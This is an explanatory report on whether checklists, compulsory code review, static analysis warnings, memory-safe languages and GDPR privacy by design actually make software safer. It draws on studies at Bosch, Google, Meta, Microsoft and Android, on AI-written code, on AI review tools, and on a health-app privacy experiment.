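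The same problem affects data from real companies. Braz and colleagues cite research by Smarjov on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. Outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. The checklist may have prevented some flaws, but it may also have reminded developers that security mattered, and teams that complete a checklist may be more careful anyway.

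### Giving reviewers work to do

In the older practice of formal inspection, engineers read the code separately and then met to agree on a list of defects. Researchers often compared checklists with more demanding ways of reading. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, trained 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in two methods. The first used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every variable had the correct type. The second gave each developer a role with set steps. A "code analyst" wrote down what each part of the program did and compared this with the specification. A "tester" devised test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them.

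Each developer used both methods, on different code. Pairs of developers found more defects with the roles than with the checklist, and spent less time per defect. Part of the advantage may come from the pairing, because two people with different roles are less likely to find the same defects than two people with the same checklist. The gap was similar in *Using Inspection Technology* (2000), where teams reviewing design documents found 58% of the defects with roles and 43% with a checklist. But a good checklist can outperform more elaborate methods. In *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, a checklist written for the type of program under review was the most effective of three techniques overall.

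Laitenberger and colleagues argue that checklists rarely explain how to answer their questions and do not require readers to record their analysis. At Bosch, the researchers used the analysts' descriptions and the testers' test cases to confirm that the developers had followed the steps. A completed security checklist shows a manager that the reviewer ticked "yes" beside a question about password hashing, but not whether the reviewer looked at the algorithm or knew that MD5 was unsafe.

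## Compulsory code review at software companies

Google and Meta require code review. Meta (2022), describing its own review tools, says that engineers must review every change "without exception". A company can easily check that each change has an approval, but the approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

### What Google requires

One of Google's first employees introduced code review there and later said, according to *Modern Code Review*, that its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. By 2016, more than 25,000 people were writing and reviewing about 20,000 changes each working day under Google's review requirement.

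A code change at Google needs up to three kinds of approval, according to a book chapter by Google engineers on the website Abseil. Another engineer has to approve it, and so does an owner of that part of the codebase, often a team's technical lead, unless the author is an owner. Someone with what Google calls "readability" in the programming language also has to confirm that the code follows the language's style. One person can usually give all the approvals. Greiler, in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, says the average review takes about four hours, compared with more than 15 at some other companies, and attributes the speed to using a single reviewer and keeping changes small.

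None of these approvals is specifically about security. A reviewer could confirm that the order page works, belongs in its directory and follows the style guide without asking whether it checks who placed the order. Some changes also go to specialists such as security reviewers, but *Modern Code Review* did not interview the developers who deal with them. Unless the company also asks reviewers to look for security flaws, they are in much the same position as the uninstructed group in the checklist experiment.

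Microsoft's rules were looser when researchers studied them. Each team had its own review policy, and the company's review tool let authors submit changes without approval.

### What reviewers comment on

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code reviews with what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. The main reason people gave for reviewing code was to find defects, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work, and produced alternative solutions.

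The comments may understate how many defects reviewers catch. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded cases where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Review may also prevent defects that no comment mentions, because people take more care over code that a colleague will read.

Managers who expect code review to catch vulnerabilities are probably expecting too much. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change they are reviewing. A missing ownership check, such as one that would stop customers from seeing each other's orders, is especially hard to spot because every line on the screen may be correct. The reviewer has to work out how the page decides whose orders to show, and then notice that the check is missing.

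### Review and defects after release

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether carefully reviewed code has fewer defects after release. They found that components in three open-source projects tended to have more defects when a low share of changes had been reviewed or when reviewers had not participated actively.

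Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis with the original data on one of the projects, Qt, and then applied it to Google's Chrome browser. They built statistical models of the number of defects in each directory of code, using the directory's size, earlier defects, number of contributors and similar factors. They then checked how much the models improved when they added measures of review, such as the length of discussions and the number of changes that only their own author had approved.

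Adding the review measures barely improved the models. For one release of Qt, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects (on a logarithmic scale) with the review measures and 61% without them. For the next release, the figures were 66% and 64%. The influence of individual measures also varied between releases. Longer discussions were a fairly strong predictor in Qt but not in Chrome. McIntosh told Krutauz and colleagues that he did not think review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

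The Chrome result is good evidence against judging a component's safety by how much reviewers discussed it, but much weaker evidence about whether companies should require review at all. Chrome requires review of every change, so its data can't show what would happen without that requirement. The models also control for earlier defects, which could hide part of the benefit of review, since careless reviewing may have caused some of those defects. The researchers counted defects of every kind, and a measure that fails to predict ordinary bugs might still matter for vulnerabilities.

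### Meeting the rule in form only

The simplest way to comply without really reviewing is to approve a change and write nothing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where about half of all changes got a human approval with no written comment, both before and after AI tools spread through the company. Some of these approvals were surely fine, since a good three-line change may need no comment, but the records don't show which reviewers had read the code.

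Engineers can also submit more code than anyone will read properly. Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed if the reviewer read more than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, the 160-line change in the checklist experiment would take 48 minutes to review, and a 2,000-line change would take ten hours. Few reviewers will spend more than a working day on a colleague's change, but one approval satisfies the rule for both changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes of at least 500 lines made up an average of 10% of each developer's changes in early 2025 and 14% in April 2026.

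The choice of reviewer matters too. Meta uses software to recommend reviewers. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had tuned it to reduce waiting time by predicting who would take any action on a change. Engineers complained that it often picked people who didn't know the relevant code. For risky changes, Meta retrained it to favour people who knew the files and had commented on similar work. A candidate's record of commenting accounted for under 2% of the old model's decisions and 38% of the new one's.

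### Reminders for overdue reviews

Companies have run better experiments on the speed of reviews than on their quality. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) tested a system at Microsoft that predicts how long a change should take and sends a reminder when it is late. Over nine months, the researchers randomly divided 12,356 overdue changes from 147 code repositories into three groups. One group got no reminders and another got basic ones. For the third group, the system worked out whether the author or a reviewer was causing the delay and addressed the reminder to that person. It waited if anyone had worked on the change in the past day.

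Choosing whom to remind, and when, evidently made a large difference. The average change stayed open for 197 hours without a reminder, 113 hours with the basic version and 78 hours with the full version. Developers marked 73% of the full version's reminders as helpful, compared with 44% of the basic version's.

The difference between the groups may overstate the benefit, because Maddila and colleagues randomised changes rather than people. A reviewer with two overdue changes might have dealt with the one that triggered a reminder and left the other waiting. Maddila and colleagues also judged the system by completion times and developers' opinions of the reminders, not by what reviewers found, so a reviewer who responded to a reminder by promptly approving a change unread would have counted as a success.

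Meta's trial partly dealt with both problems. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of Meta's research, says the company kept people who often reviewed each other's code in the same group where it could. For 28 days, about 15,000 developers worked with reminders for changes left untouched for 24 hours, and about 16,000 worked without them. With reminders, the average waiting time fell by 7% and the share of changes that took more than three days fell by 12%. These effects look much smaller than Microsoft's, but Meta averaged over all changes, including the majority that never became overdue.

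Meta worried that faster reviews might mean more rubber-stamping, so it also measured "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. It found no statistically significant fall, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was only just large enough to detect the 7% drop in waiting time and may have missed a small drop in attention. Eyeball Time also does not measure how many flaws reviewers noticed.

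### Extra reviewers for risky changes

Paraspatki and colleagues tried to make reviews more thorough instead of faster. An AI model at Meta scores each code change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For five weeks, they took the riskiest 5% of changes, 15,794 in all, and randomly assigned about half to a stricter process. The system added an expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge a change without resolving the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

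Reviewers wrote 6% more comments under the stricter process, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 10%. The whole process took only 0.45% longer.

The benefit of the extra review to Meta is less clear. Adding another reviewer would by itself have produced some of the extra comments, and total reviewing time rose by only 1%. The main measure of success was also the same score that had triggered the warning. Engineers could avoid the extra review by reworking a change until its score fell, and the researchers report that they often did. The reworking may have made the code safer, or it may only have lowered the model's score. Counting the incidents that followed would be a stronger test.

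### When AI writes most of the code

Compulsory review depends on reviewers keeping up with authors. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged changes, within a year. By the end of the study, active developers were producing an average of 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

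The total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This is how review changed over the study:

| Share of changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
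| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so reviewers had not obviously become lazier. They handled the extra work by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. The company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. It never restored thorough human review to its earlier speed, and instead sent fewer changes through it.

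This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but the pattern extends beyond it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. When a code change had no trace of AI use, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace. Human comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, even for changes with no trace of AI use. Some of those changes were probably AI-written too, since not every tool leaves a trace.

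*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Two thirds came from people who did not own the code. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. Google's owner-approval rule aims to give changes from non-owners more scrutiny.

### What a revert rate can show

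Despite all this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, made up a slightly smaller share of changes at the end of the study than at the start. After submitting an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix, rather than a new feature, than they were after other changes.

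These results are evidence against the fear that AI-written code would constantly break the product. They are weak evidence about safety, because people revert a change only when they notice a problem. An order page without an ownership check works normally for every honest customer, so nobody has a reason to revert it. If someone discovers the flaw a year later, an engineer will probably add the missing check rather than revert the page. With less human review, fewer people are also in a position to notice such flaws. He and colleagues warn that revert rates miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

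The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays the same. If one change in a thousand introduces a serious vulnerability, a company that triples its changes will introduce three times as many vulnerabilities. By He and colleagues' estimate, the number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, and the number of bug fixes rose to 2.6 times. They could not tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

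To check whether its review still protects users, a company could plant known flaws in a sample of changes, as in the checklist study, and count how many its reviewers catch. It could also have security specialists examine a random sample of merged changes, including ones that no human reviewed.

### AI reviewers

Whether the company in He and colleagues' study became less safe depends largely on how good its AI reviewers were. He and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. Much of what companies publish is about speed. Atlassian's *how we cut pr cycle time with ai code reviews* reports that the time to complete a change fell by 45% after the company made its own AI tool the first reviewer of every change. Faster reviews are not necessarily better, and Atlassian has an interest in promoting the tool.

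AI reviewers will probably help, because they don't get tired or bored, and a company can tell them to look for security flaws in every change, an instruction human reviewers would soon start to ignore. They could also free people to concentrate on the riskiest code, much as Meta's risk score does. But an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code, especially if both rely on the same incomplete description of the task.

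## Automated checks and safe defaults in company codebases

Companies were adding automated comments to code reviews long before they had AI reviewers. Facebook (now Meta) did this with Infer, a static analysis tool it acquired in 2013. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that engineers fixed almost none of the problems Infer found when they were given a list, but over 70% when Infer commented on a code change they had just submitted for review.

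### How Infer works

At first, Infer checked mainly for faults that crash an app or waste its memory. Suppose one function in a shopping app looks up a customer and returns nothing if it finds no match. A second function reads the customer's address from that result, so the app crashes whenever there is no match. A tool that checks one function at a time will miss this fault because each function looks reasonable by itself.

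Infer works out a short summary of each function, stating what must be true for the function to run safely and what will be true afterwards. The first function's summary would record that the function can return nothing. When Infer reaches the second function, it uses this summary instead of analysing the first function again, and finds that the second uses the result without checking it. This lets Infer follow a fault through a long chain of functions. One fault it found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took 61 steps to trace.

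The summaries also make Infer fast enough for code review. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that Infer analysed the whole codebase every night, which could take over four hours, and stored the results. When an engineer submitted a change, Infer analysed only the changed functions and those that depended on them, and it had to comment within ten minutes on average. Its comments appeared beside the relevant lines in engineers' existing code review tool. By default, they covered only problems that the change had introduced.

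### Why engineers ignored the list

In the first deployment, Infer ran overnight on Facebook's whole Android codebase. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms, but the engineers acted on almost none of the problems they were assigned. When the team had Infer comment during code review instead, with the same analysis and rate of false alarms, the fix rate rose to over 70%.

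This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's other engineers, who gave two explanations. The first was that switching tasks takes effort. An engineer who gets a report about unrelated code has to put aside the current problem, work out what the other code does, and then find their place again. During code review, they are already thinking about the relevant code. The second was that the right person can be hard to find. Whoever introduced an old fault may have left the company or moved on to other work, whereas a comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone who knows the code.

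Both explanations are plausible, but Facebook did not randomly assign faults to the list or to code review. The list covered faults already in the codebase, and the code review comments covered new ones. A fault that has been in an app for a year without causing complaints may not be worth fixing. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) report a similar difference. The developers they surveyed considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building their code to be real, but only 21% of those flagged in code that Google had already accepted. Testing and review had presumably removed most of the serious faults by then.

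Repairing old code also means testing and reviewing it again, while an open change has to be tested and reviewed anyway. A colleague reviewing the change can see Infer's comment and ask why the author ignored it. The two measurements may differ as well, since Facebook counts a report as acted on if any update makes it disappear from the change, even if the engineer rewrote the code for another reason.

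The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 to 30 problems on the list. It is unclear how much of it comes from timing and how much from the other differences. This matters little to a company deciding where to show its warnings, because moving them into code review brings all of these advantages at once.

### Google's limit on false alarms

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a free static analysis tool for Java. In 2006 it put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team filed bug reports for the most important problems. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the tool's warnings and fixed 640 of the 3,954 they reviewed, or 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

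Google's third attempt put the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had made engineers distrust the tool. Engineers could also choose their own settings, so two people working on the same code could see different warnings. Showing warnings at the right moment evidently isn't enough if engineers don't trust them.

Google's later tools limit "effective false positives", Sadowski and colleagues' term for warnings that developers see and do nothing about. A correct warning counts as one if the developer misunderstands it. For example, one check correctly flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week a developer reported the check as wrong, not realising that the function accepted only one type of placeholder. The reports stopped when the team added this fact to the warning.

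At Google, a check that comments during code review must have less than 10% effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues say they chose this figure somewhat arbitrarily, though developers seem satisfied with it. To enforce it, Google gives each warning a "Please fix" button for reviewers and a "Not useful" button for reviewers and authors. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a tool rises above 10%, Google turns the tool off until its owner improves it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" over 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. These figures probably overstate how useful the warnings are, because they leave out developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything.

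Google sets a stricter standard for checks in the compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software. Its engineers ignored compiler warnings, so Google made the new checks produce errors, which stop the build. Such a check must be easy to understand, concern correctness rather than style, and never block correct code. Before switching it on, the team responsible searches the whole codebase for existing cases, generates fixes and sends them to the code's owners for review. Of the developers surveyed after receiving such a fix, 57% were happy to have it and 2% objected.

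Engineers can't pass this gate by promising to fix the problem later. They meet it while still writing the code, and they don't have to clean up other people's old faults first. But it only works for faults that a tool can recognise with near certainty. It would not normally catch a missing ownership check on an order page, because a general-purpose compiler has no information about which customers may see which orders.

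### Warnings that are less certain

A tool tuned to raise fewer false alarms will miss more faults. Facebook accepts more false alarms for security than for crashes, because an undetected vulnerability can do more harm. Its security tool, Zoncolan, starts from data that outsiders control and traces it to places in the code where it could cause damage. For example, it can detect that an attacker could redirect a form for adding someone to a group so that it deletes the user's account instead.

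Who receives a Zoncolan warning depends on how reliable the warning is. The most reliable go straight to the author of the change. Others go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change and help the author rewrite it. The rest go on a list for security engineers, who pass on the genuine problems with advice on how to fix them. Over six months, Facebook prevented 211 severe problems during code review and found another 122 through the list. About 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action.

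So lists can work if reading them is somebody's job. The engineers who ignored Infer's list had other work, and nobody had told them to put it aside.

The fix rate is also an imperfect measure of a tool's value. Facebook's engineers fixed only about half of the problems reported by a later version of Infer that looked for faults between parts of a program running at the same time. They still valued the reports because such faults are very hard to find by other means. Sheridan (2012), drawing on experience of introducing these tools, warns in *Deploying Static Analysis* that counting fixes can lead developers to work on unimportant or obsolete code, where there may be more warnings to clear. This raises the count without much benefit to the product's users.

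### Does obeying the rule prevent faults?

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested whether violations of coding rules correlate with actual faults. They studied MISRA C, a set of 141 rules for using the C programming language in safety-critical systems, which car companies created and other industries widely adopted. They examined a driver of about 91,000 lines for a small card that let phones receive television. Its developers at the chip company NXP had not followed MISRA C, so the code contained thousands of violations that nobody had tried to remove.

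Boogerd and Moonen followed each rule violation through 214 versions of the software and counted a match if a developer later changed or deleted the violating line while fixing a known fault. About 17% of all lines were involved in such a fix, so a rule was more useful than picking lines at random only if more than 17% of its violations were matches.

The code violated 72 of the 141 rules. For nine of these, violations matched faults significantly more often than chance by Boogerd and Moonen's test, with 24% to 50% of each rule's violations matching a fault. For another 29, no violation matched a fault.

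Even the result for the nine rules looks overstated. Four of them were violated only twice each, and for each of those rules one violation matched a fault. Two lines picked at random would include at least one match 31% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the rules work. The other five rules concern function declarations, pointer conversions, expressions and control flow. The best supported is rule 14.2, which bans statements with no effect. The code violated it 258 times, and 26% of those violations matched a fault.

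The result for the 29 rules without a match also calls for caution, because 16 of them had fewer than ten violations, too few to show that a rule is useless.

Obeying a useless rule can do harm, because any edit may introduce a new fault or expose a hidden one. Boogerd and Moonen cite a study by Adams in which 15% of corrections introduced a new fault. At that rate, if developers rewrote 100 lines to satisfy a rule and only five of those lines contained faults, they would remove at most five faults and add about 15. By this standard, fixing existing violations would have been counterproductive for about 60 of the 72 rules.

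That is probably too pessimistic. Adams measured corrections to faults, and a small edit to satisfy a style rule is presumably less risky. The matching method also misses some useful rules. If a developer fixes a fault by adding a forgotten check, the new line matches no earlier violation. The method also leaves out faults that nobody had found by the end of the project. The argument applies mainly to old code, because a developer who follows the rule from the start has nothing to rewrite. This is another reason to show warnings while the code is still new.

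A year later, Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the study on television software from the same company. Ten of the 88 rules broken there predicted faults better than chance, but only two, rule 8.1 on declaring functions and rule 12.13 on expressions, had also done so in the first project. One rule accounted for 83% of all violations. If the useful rules differ this much between two projects at one company, an industry-wide list will contain many that don't help a particular team. Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others as they prove to predict faults.

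These studies show that a team can comply perfectly with rules, at considerable expense, without making its software more reliable. They concern faults in general, so they don't show whether security rules would do better or worse.

### AI agents that repair warnings

The effort developers spend on static analysis warnings is falling quickly. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) built CodeCureAgent, an AI agent that works through these warnings without a developer's help. It reads the surrounding code to decide whether a warning is genuine, repairs genuine problems, and marks false alarms so that the analyser stops reporting them. It then checks that the program still builds, that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and that the program passes its tests. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

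Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 open-source Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. The agent's changes passed all three checks for 96.8% of the warnings. One of the researchers examined 291 warnings by hand, each from a different rule, and judged that the agent had handled 86.3% correctly. Each warning took about four minutes and cost 2.9 cents. At that price, processing all 95,083 warnings the researchers found in their wider set of projects would cost about $2,800.

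An agent like this could work through the kind of list that Facebook's engineers ignored. It can switch tasks easily and study unfamiliar code in minutes. But it also makes needless fixes much easier, so a company could make thousands of them without asking whether the rules are any good.

In an example from Joos and colleagues, the analyser flagged a piece of data as unused and recommended deleting it. But a library used that data to generate other code, so deleting it would have broken the program. The agent therefore checks whether a warning is genuine before it edits anything.

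Those decisions were sometimes wrong. Of the 100 hand-checked warnings that the agent had dismissed as false alarms, 19 were genuine. Wrongly dismissing a security warning could be worse than leaving it alone, since nobody will see it again. Eight of the 178 repairs that passed all the automatic checks were also incorrect.

Almost 88% of the 1,000 warnings concerned "code smells", meaning code that is untidy or hard to maintain, and only about 3% concerned security, so the study is weak evidence of how well agents repair vulnerabilities. Newer models are much more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes. But someone still has to decide which rules matter, and reviewers already struggle to keep up with AI-written changes.

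### Safe libraries

A company can avoid many warnings and repairs by making the underlying mistakes impossible, or at least difficult. When Facebook's engineers were designing Zoncolan, a static analysis tool, they reviewed past severe security bugs and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. Most of the bugs were no longer relevant because a programming language or framework now prevented them.

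One example is script injection. Suppose a shop lets customers write product reviews and copies their text straight into its web pages. An attacker can submit code as a review, and it will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Developers can prevent this by converting special characters, but they have to remember to do it every time they display text. Facebook adopted XHP, which builds web pages out of structured elements and treats inserted text as text rather than code. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the widespread use of XHP made it possible to build pages free of script injection by design.

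Facebook gives no figures for XHP, so this example is weaker evidence than the fix rates. But XHP protects developers while they do something they have to do anyway, even if they have never heard of script injection. That helps to explain why Spring's password hashing, which was optional, did so little for the unprompted students in the password experiment.

### Android's move to memory-safe languages

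The best data on safe defaults come from Google's Android. Memory-safety bugs have been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. They arise because C and C++ let a program read or write memory outside the space reserved for its data. For instance, a phone that opens an image crafted by an attacker may overwrite part of its own memory and give the attacker control. Rust, a newer language, can do the same low-level work as C and C++, but its compiler rejects most code that could cause these bugs. Java and Kotlin, which Android uses for other parts of the system, also prevent them.

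Google concentrated on new code instead of rewriting all the old code. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reported from Google's figures that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of Android's total over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

The share exaggerates the improvement because it also falls when people find more vulnerabilities of other kinds. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 in 2024. Together with the shares, these counts imply about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and up to 160 in 2024. With only 70 others in 2024, 50 memory-safety vulnerabilities would have been 42% of the total instead of 24%. The count itself fell by more than three quarters, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

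The total may have changed a great deal since then. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes more fixes in one month than the earlier figures imply for most of 2024. The two totals may not cover exactly the same components, but the 2025 share is a poor guide to the share in 2026.

Rust is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the count. Most of the decline, from 223 a year to 85, had happened by 2022, when Google's engineers had written very little Rust. Greater use of Java and Kotlin and the steady repair of flaws in old code may have contributed. Google also isolates parts of the system from each other, runs static analysis and uses a memory manager called Scudo that makes some flaws impossible to exploit. Changes in what security researchers look for could matter too.

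Comparing the languages directly gives stronger evidence for Rust. Android contained about five million lines of Rust in 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. With only one case, chance could have affected the Rust figure, but the true rate is probably no more than about 1 per million. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Some flaws in the Rust code surely remain undiscovered, but it would take thousands of them to close the gap.

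The one vulnerability was in a part of the code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets developers do things that its compiler can't fully check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Google can't ban unsafe code because an operating system needs some of it to work with hardware and older code. But Google can give it extra scrutiny, which is easier because the label shows reviewers where it is.

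Rust also seems to have saved Google's engineers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the engineers wrote in both languages. But Google did not assign languages at random, and new Rust components may be easier to work on than old C++ ones. If the savings are real, they remove one of the usual reasons for neglecting security, since engineers with a deadline have no incentive to go back to the less safe language.

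Memory-safe languages prevent only one family of flaws. An order page written in Rust would still show one customer's purchases to another if the developer forgot to check that the order belonged to the person viewing it.

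## Privacy by design under European data protection law

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has held companies responsible for decisions such as whether a shop has a good reason to keep a customer's date of birth. A compiler can reject code that misuses memory, but it can't check these decisions, and developers often make them while concentrating on something else. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks that raised privacy questions. Only 11 of the 90 solutions fully complied with the law.

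### What the law asks of a system's builders

Article 25 of the GDPR requires privacy by design. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person, must build data protection into its systems from the start. By default, those systems should process only the data that each purpose requires. The duty falls on the organisation rather than on individual engineers, but engineers have to carry it out.

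Other parts of the law set out what the system has to protect. Under purpose limitation, a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels needs a separate legal basis to use them for an incompatible purpose, such as selling them to an insurer. Data minimisation means the shop shouldn't collect dates of birth it doesn't need. Where a company relies on consent, people must freely agree to a specific use of their data and be able to change their minds. People can also ask a company to delete their data, and it must do so unless it has a legal ground for keeping it. Article 5(2) requires the company to be able to show that it follows the principles.

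These principles are hard to turn into code because they depend on facts outside the code. The same line of code can fetch every customer's email address for a delivery notice, which is lawful, or for an advertisement, which may not be. Article 25 also lets companies take cost and risk into account, so it sets no fixed standard for compliance.

For *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) asked 36 developers from GitHub to design a website for consulting doctors online. They told the developers to treat privacy as a requirement, but also suggested earning money from advertising and from sharing data with insurers. Ten developers said that privacy conflicted with the other requirements, 12 had trouble relating the principles to techniques they could implement, and 14 weren't sure whether they had succeeded. One complained that "striving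 for perfection has no borders". Sixteen of the designs did not include anonymisation.

The developers' own reports were unreliable. Ten said they had done a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could harm people's privacy, but Senarath and Arachchilage judged only two of these successful. The developers who did those two had training in the method. Because every participant received the privacy instruction, the study can't show how much the instruction helped.

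### Three tasks in a health app

Horstmann and colleagues included a comparison group. They built a working app in which patients book appointments and can let doctors see their health records. They paid each developer €315 to spend up to five hours in a laboratory adding to it. They randomly divided the developers into three groups of ten. They didn't mention privacy to the first group. They told the second group, at the start and end of the task description, to comply with privacy rules. The third group got the same instruction and could also send chat messages to a certified data protection officer.

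The developers all began by fixing the app's backup function, which left out one table of data. This task raised no privacy question, but it showed them that backups existed and what they contained.

Next, a user asked the company to delete their account. A developer can delete the user's records from the live database, but the latest backup still contains the user's name and medical history. If the server fails and the company restores that backup, the user's records return. A compliant solution therefore had to delete or anonymise the user's data in every backup. Twenty-five developers cleared the live database, but only three fully dealt with the backups. Another cleared only one backup, and one deleted every backup, which removed the user's data but left nothing to restore after a failure.

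This standard is demanding. A company could instead let old backups expire on a fixed schedule and repeat the deletion whenever it restores one, and some lawyers would probably accept that. But a developer still has to remember the backups to set this up.

The third task was to finish a search function that showed doctors how earlier patients with a given illness had been treated. The simplest version searches everyone's records, so any doctor can read about other doctors' patients. Developers could comply by limiting the search to the doctor's own patients, using the app's existing permission system, or showing treatments without identifying details. Six complied fully and three partly.

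Finally, the developers had to let an administrator email advertisements to all users. To comply, the code had to check that each user had agreed to receive them. The app had no way to record consent, so they had to build one. Thirteen developers got the emails working, and none of them checked for consent. Two others, both with access to the expert, built a consent check but didn't finish the email function.

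### How many solutions complied

Horstmann and colleagues report in their abstract that 79 of the 90 solutions did not comply, and that the three groups made 3, 6 and 8 compliant attempts, 17 in total. The 79 failures and 17 attempts add up to 96 rather than 90 because both totals include six partly compliant solutions, such as the one that cleared a single backup.

| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Neither | Total |
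|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 | 27 | 30 |
| Prompted | 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 |
| Prompted, with an expert on chat | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 73 | 90 |

The 79 non-compliant solutions also include unfinished work. Developers produced working features in only 58 of the 90 cases, and the individual results suggest that roughly 30 of the 79 didn't work. Some of those developers might have dealt with privacy if they had got further. Even among the features that worked, only about one in seven fully complied.

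### Developers who saw the problem

In interviews after the tasks, 28 of the 30 developers said patient data shouldn't simply be open to every doctor. Twenty-two brought up consent for the advertisements. Ten said the user's data had to be removed from the backups, but only two of them had removed it.

These figures overstate what the developers had in mind while programming, because the interviewer asked what each task required for privacy, a much more specific prompt than the one in the instructions. Still, most of the developers evidently knew enough to recognise the problems once someone pointed to them.

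The developers in the health app study also had little confidence in their work. Twelve of the 30 were not at all confident that their solutions complied, and the only one who was extremely confident had no compliant solutions. Many suspected that they hadn't met the requirement and submitted the work anyway, whereas some freelancers in the password experiments wrongly believed that they had met theirs.

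Some developers said they had run out of time. This was probably true for a few, but the average developer stopped after about three hours and 24 minutes of the five hours available. Ten said they left existing problems in the app alone because these weren't theirs to fix. One had noticed something but reasoned that "it's already in the project, so it's not my fault". Others assumed that users had already given consent, or took the app's current level of privacy as the standard to match.

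### Why so few asked the expert

Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked any questions. Of the others, one was "kind of afraid of asking too much", one wanted to get the tasks done, and some didn't know what to ask or thought they needed no help. Another claimed not to have noticed the chat, although the screen recording showed this developer reading the privacy instruction and using the chat window. Four said afterwards that they should have asked more.

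The developers who did write to the expert mostly wanted to confirm a plan they already had. One asked whether the user's data had to be deleted from the backups too, and later called the answer "kind of obvious". The developer who used the chat most apologised for "bugging" the expert, even though the expert's only job in the study was to answer such questions.

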